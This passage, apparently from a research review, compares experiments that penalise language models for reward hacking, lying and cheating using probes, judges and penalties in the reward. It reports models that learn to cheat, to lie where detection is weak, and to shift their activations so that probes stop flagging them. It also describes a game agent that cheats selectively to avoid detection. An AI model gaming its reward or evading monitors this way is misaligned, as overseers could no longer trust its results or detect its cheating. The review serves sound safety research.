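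A better definition of the violation might have closed this gap. Jiang and colleagues argue that a detector should learn to recognise attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeed, just as a chess player who consults an engine and still loses has cheated. Most detectors they trained only on successful cheating were worse than guessing at telling attempts from honest work. Detectors trained on attempts scored the attempt higher than the honest work at least 94% of the time.

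Wong and colleagues then combined several of their findings on the other two tasks. They lowered the detectors' thresholds, used easier examples, and either screened with a probe or applied a penalty with a stronger judge. On the medical questions, both combinations reduced flattery by 22–23 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole. The combination with the probe lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the one with the judge did not lower it.

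That probe flagged 75% of the flattering recorded answers and 48% of the rest, so it would be useless for accusing anyone. So many false positives were acceptable in screening because dropping an honest answer removes some training data but doesn't teach the model to avoid honest answers.

The biography task was harder. The improved judge reduced invented facts by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced them by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the recorded hacks, but it caught only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Even with the judge, only 32% of the models' claims were true, compared with 49% for models trained without the loophole. The researchers conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

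### How the detector's verdict reaches the model

A penalty in the reward gives one score for each attempt, or at most one for each part of it. Training can use a probe more directly, because a probe is a mathematical function of the model's activations and a developer can calculate how to adjust the model to lower the probe's score. The model then doesn't have to produce an evasive answer by chance before training can reinforce it.

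*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) compared the two methods. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems with a faulty grading system, told it about the flaws and instructed it not to exploit them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to exploit them anyway. The main detector summarised the model's activations over the course of an answer. The researchers prepared the detector before this training, using examples of cheating written by another model, and did not update it. On 553 answers from a model that had learned to cheat, it flagged all 278 that cheated and 14 of the other 275.

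In the first method, the parts of an answer that the detector flagged lost 4 points, and a heavily flagged answer also lost the 4 points for passing the tests. The researchers did not divide the rewards by their standard deviation, which would have limited large penalties. Cheating stayed near zero for 720 rounds in all three runs, and the models solved more problems honestly than models trained without the penalty. Using an ordinary probe as the detector worked about as well. Both detectors still flagged nearly all of the 278 known cheating answers when the researchers gave them to the trained models.

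In the second method, training lowered the detector's score directly. This kept cheating low for about 300 rounds, but cheating then returned in all three runs. By round 720, the detector no longer flagged any of the 278 answers. Every other detector tested this way also stopped flagging answers, including in runs where cheating had stayed low.

The main detector could still tell cheating from honest work. Given a random passage of each kind, it scored the cheating passage higher about 99% of the time, but the scores had fallen below the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold might have restored the alarms. The researchers suggest recalibrating during training but did not test this.

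The amount of feedback a model gets also matters when the detector's verdict affects its reward. Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods with the same incentives. In the first, the model wrote several answers to each question and received a score for each, so it could learn which lies went undetected. In the second, it learned from a fixed set of paired answers that it had not written. The second method kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

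With the first method, models became honest if the detection rate was high or if there was a strong additional penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. A detector that caught 95% of lies produced a model that lied in 8% of its answers, while one that caught 57% produced a model that lied in 93%. At a detection rate of about 70%, strengthening the penalty reduced lying towards zero, and weakening it led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The penalty works only if the original model is honest, and it also makes it harder for the model to learn anything new.

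### Why the results disagree

The table sets out the main results. It gives the size of each penalty relative to the reward for a success.

| Study | Detector | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Exact file comparison | 0.25 to 0.75 | Cheating below 20% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Accurate probe | 2 to 10 | 1–5% of passing answers cheated |
| Jiang and colleagues | Word-based | 10 | 46% of passing answers cheated |
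| Wong and colleagues | Probe or judge that missed many hacks | 1 | Most runs hacked |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Accurate activation-based detector, in the reward | 1, plus loss of the reward | Cheating near zero |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | The same detector, optimised against directly | Not comparable | Cheating returned in all three runs |

Penalties in the reward worked when the detector caught nearly all violations and cheating no longer increased the reward. They failed when the detector missed many violations, or when it relied on something the model could easily change, such as wording or written plans. A high detection rate also means that few violations are rewarded, so the model has few successful examples from which it could learn to evade the detector.

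This account does not resolve a conflict between two findings. Wong and colleagues found that a penalty in the reward was enough to change a model's activations in a way that evaded a probe. This happened even with the accurate probe trained on this loophole, in runs where hacking never took hold. In those runs, the average score fell by 0.32 when the training data was in a different order from that in the runs the probe had learned from, but did not fall when the order was the same. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, however, found that detectors still worked after twice as many rounds with a penalty in the reward.

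Their training also restricted movement away from the original model 20 times as strongly, which may have protected the detectors. But HackTrace's probe penalty kept cheating below 3% even when that restriction was a tenth as strong as in Wong and colleagues' study. Nobody has yet varied the restriction, the detector and the form of the penalty together on one task.

Small changes to an experiment can also reverse its result. Jiang and colleagues note that Wong, Engels and Nanda themselves reported in 2025 that a probe penalty nearly eliminated reward hacking in an earlier version of the programming task.

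### Game-playing agents

Very few experiments of this kind use agents that play games. The chess tests by Palisade Research and by Phan and colleagues measured how often already-trained models cheat. There appears to be no published experiment that gives a chess-playing agent access to an engine and trains it against a statistical detector like Regan's.

The closest experiment is in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which simulates cheats that reveal hidden information, such as wallhacks in shooters. It uses two small games. In one, an agent collects items on a grid, and an honest player sees only the squares just ahead. The other is blackjack, where the cheater can see the dealer's hidden card and the order of the deck.

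After each game, a detector estimated the probability D that the player had cheated, and the cheater's reward changed by

λ × ln(1 − D),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, the cheater loses 0.11 points when D is 10%, 0.69 when it is 50% and 4.6 when it is 99%. The detector then trained on the new games with the correct labels, and the two kept adapting to each other.

The cheating agent mixed two fixed styles of play, one honest and one that used all the hidden information. Training changed only how much it used each style in a given situation, so the agent could learn to cheat when the hidden information was most valuable or when cheating was hardest to detect. The trained agents balanced their winnings against the risk of detection, much like a chess player who consults an engine for one or two moves per game.

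This experiment shows that an agent can learn selective cheating from a detector's scores, but the researchers designed the agent to do so because they wanted realistic cheaters for developing better detectors. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often selective cheating would emerge in an agent that could learn any style of play.

### Small models and known loopholes

Apart from the reasoning model that Baker and colleagues trained, the language models in these experiments have about 1 billion to 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models. Larger models might learn evasive behaviour sooner, but probes may also work better on them. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, a range too narrow to settle the question. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced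 cheating from 96% of passing answers to 4%.

Some of the cheating was also easier to produce than it would be in ordinary training. The prompts in HackTrace permitted shortcuts, and under a neutral prompt the model took them in only 0.9% of attempts. In Countdown-Code, most models cheated little until they had learned from examples that included cheating. In the tasks built by Wong and colleagues, hacking arose without such help, but the researchers still chose the loopholes.

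All these researchers could measure success because they knew the loophole. They could count violations independently of the detector, by running hidden tests or checking answers against known facts. In the programming tasks, a developer who knew the loophole could simply repair the tests. Without that knowledge, the developer can't fix the loophole, and a fall in the number of flags doesn't prove that the model has become honest.
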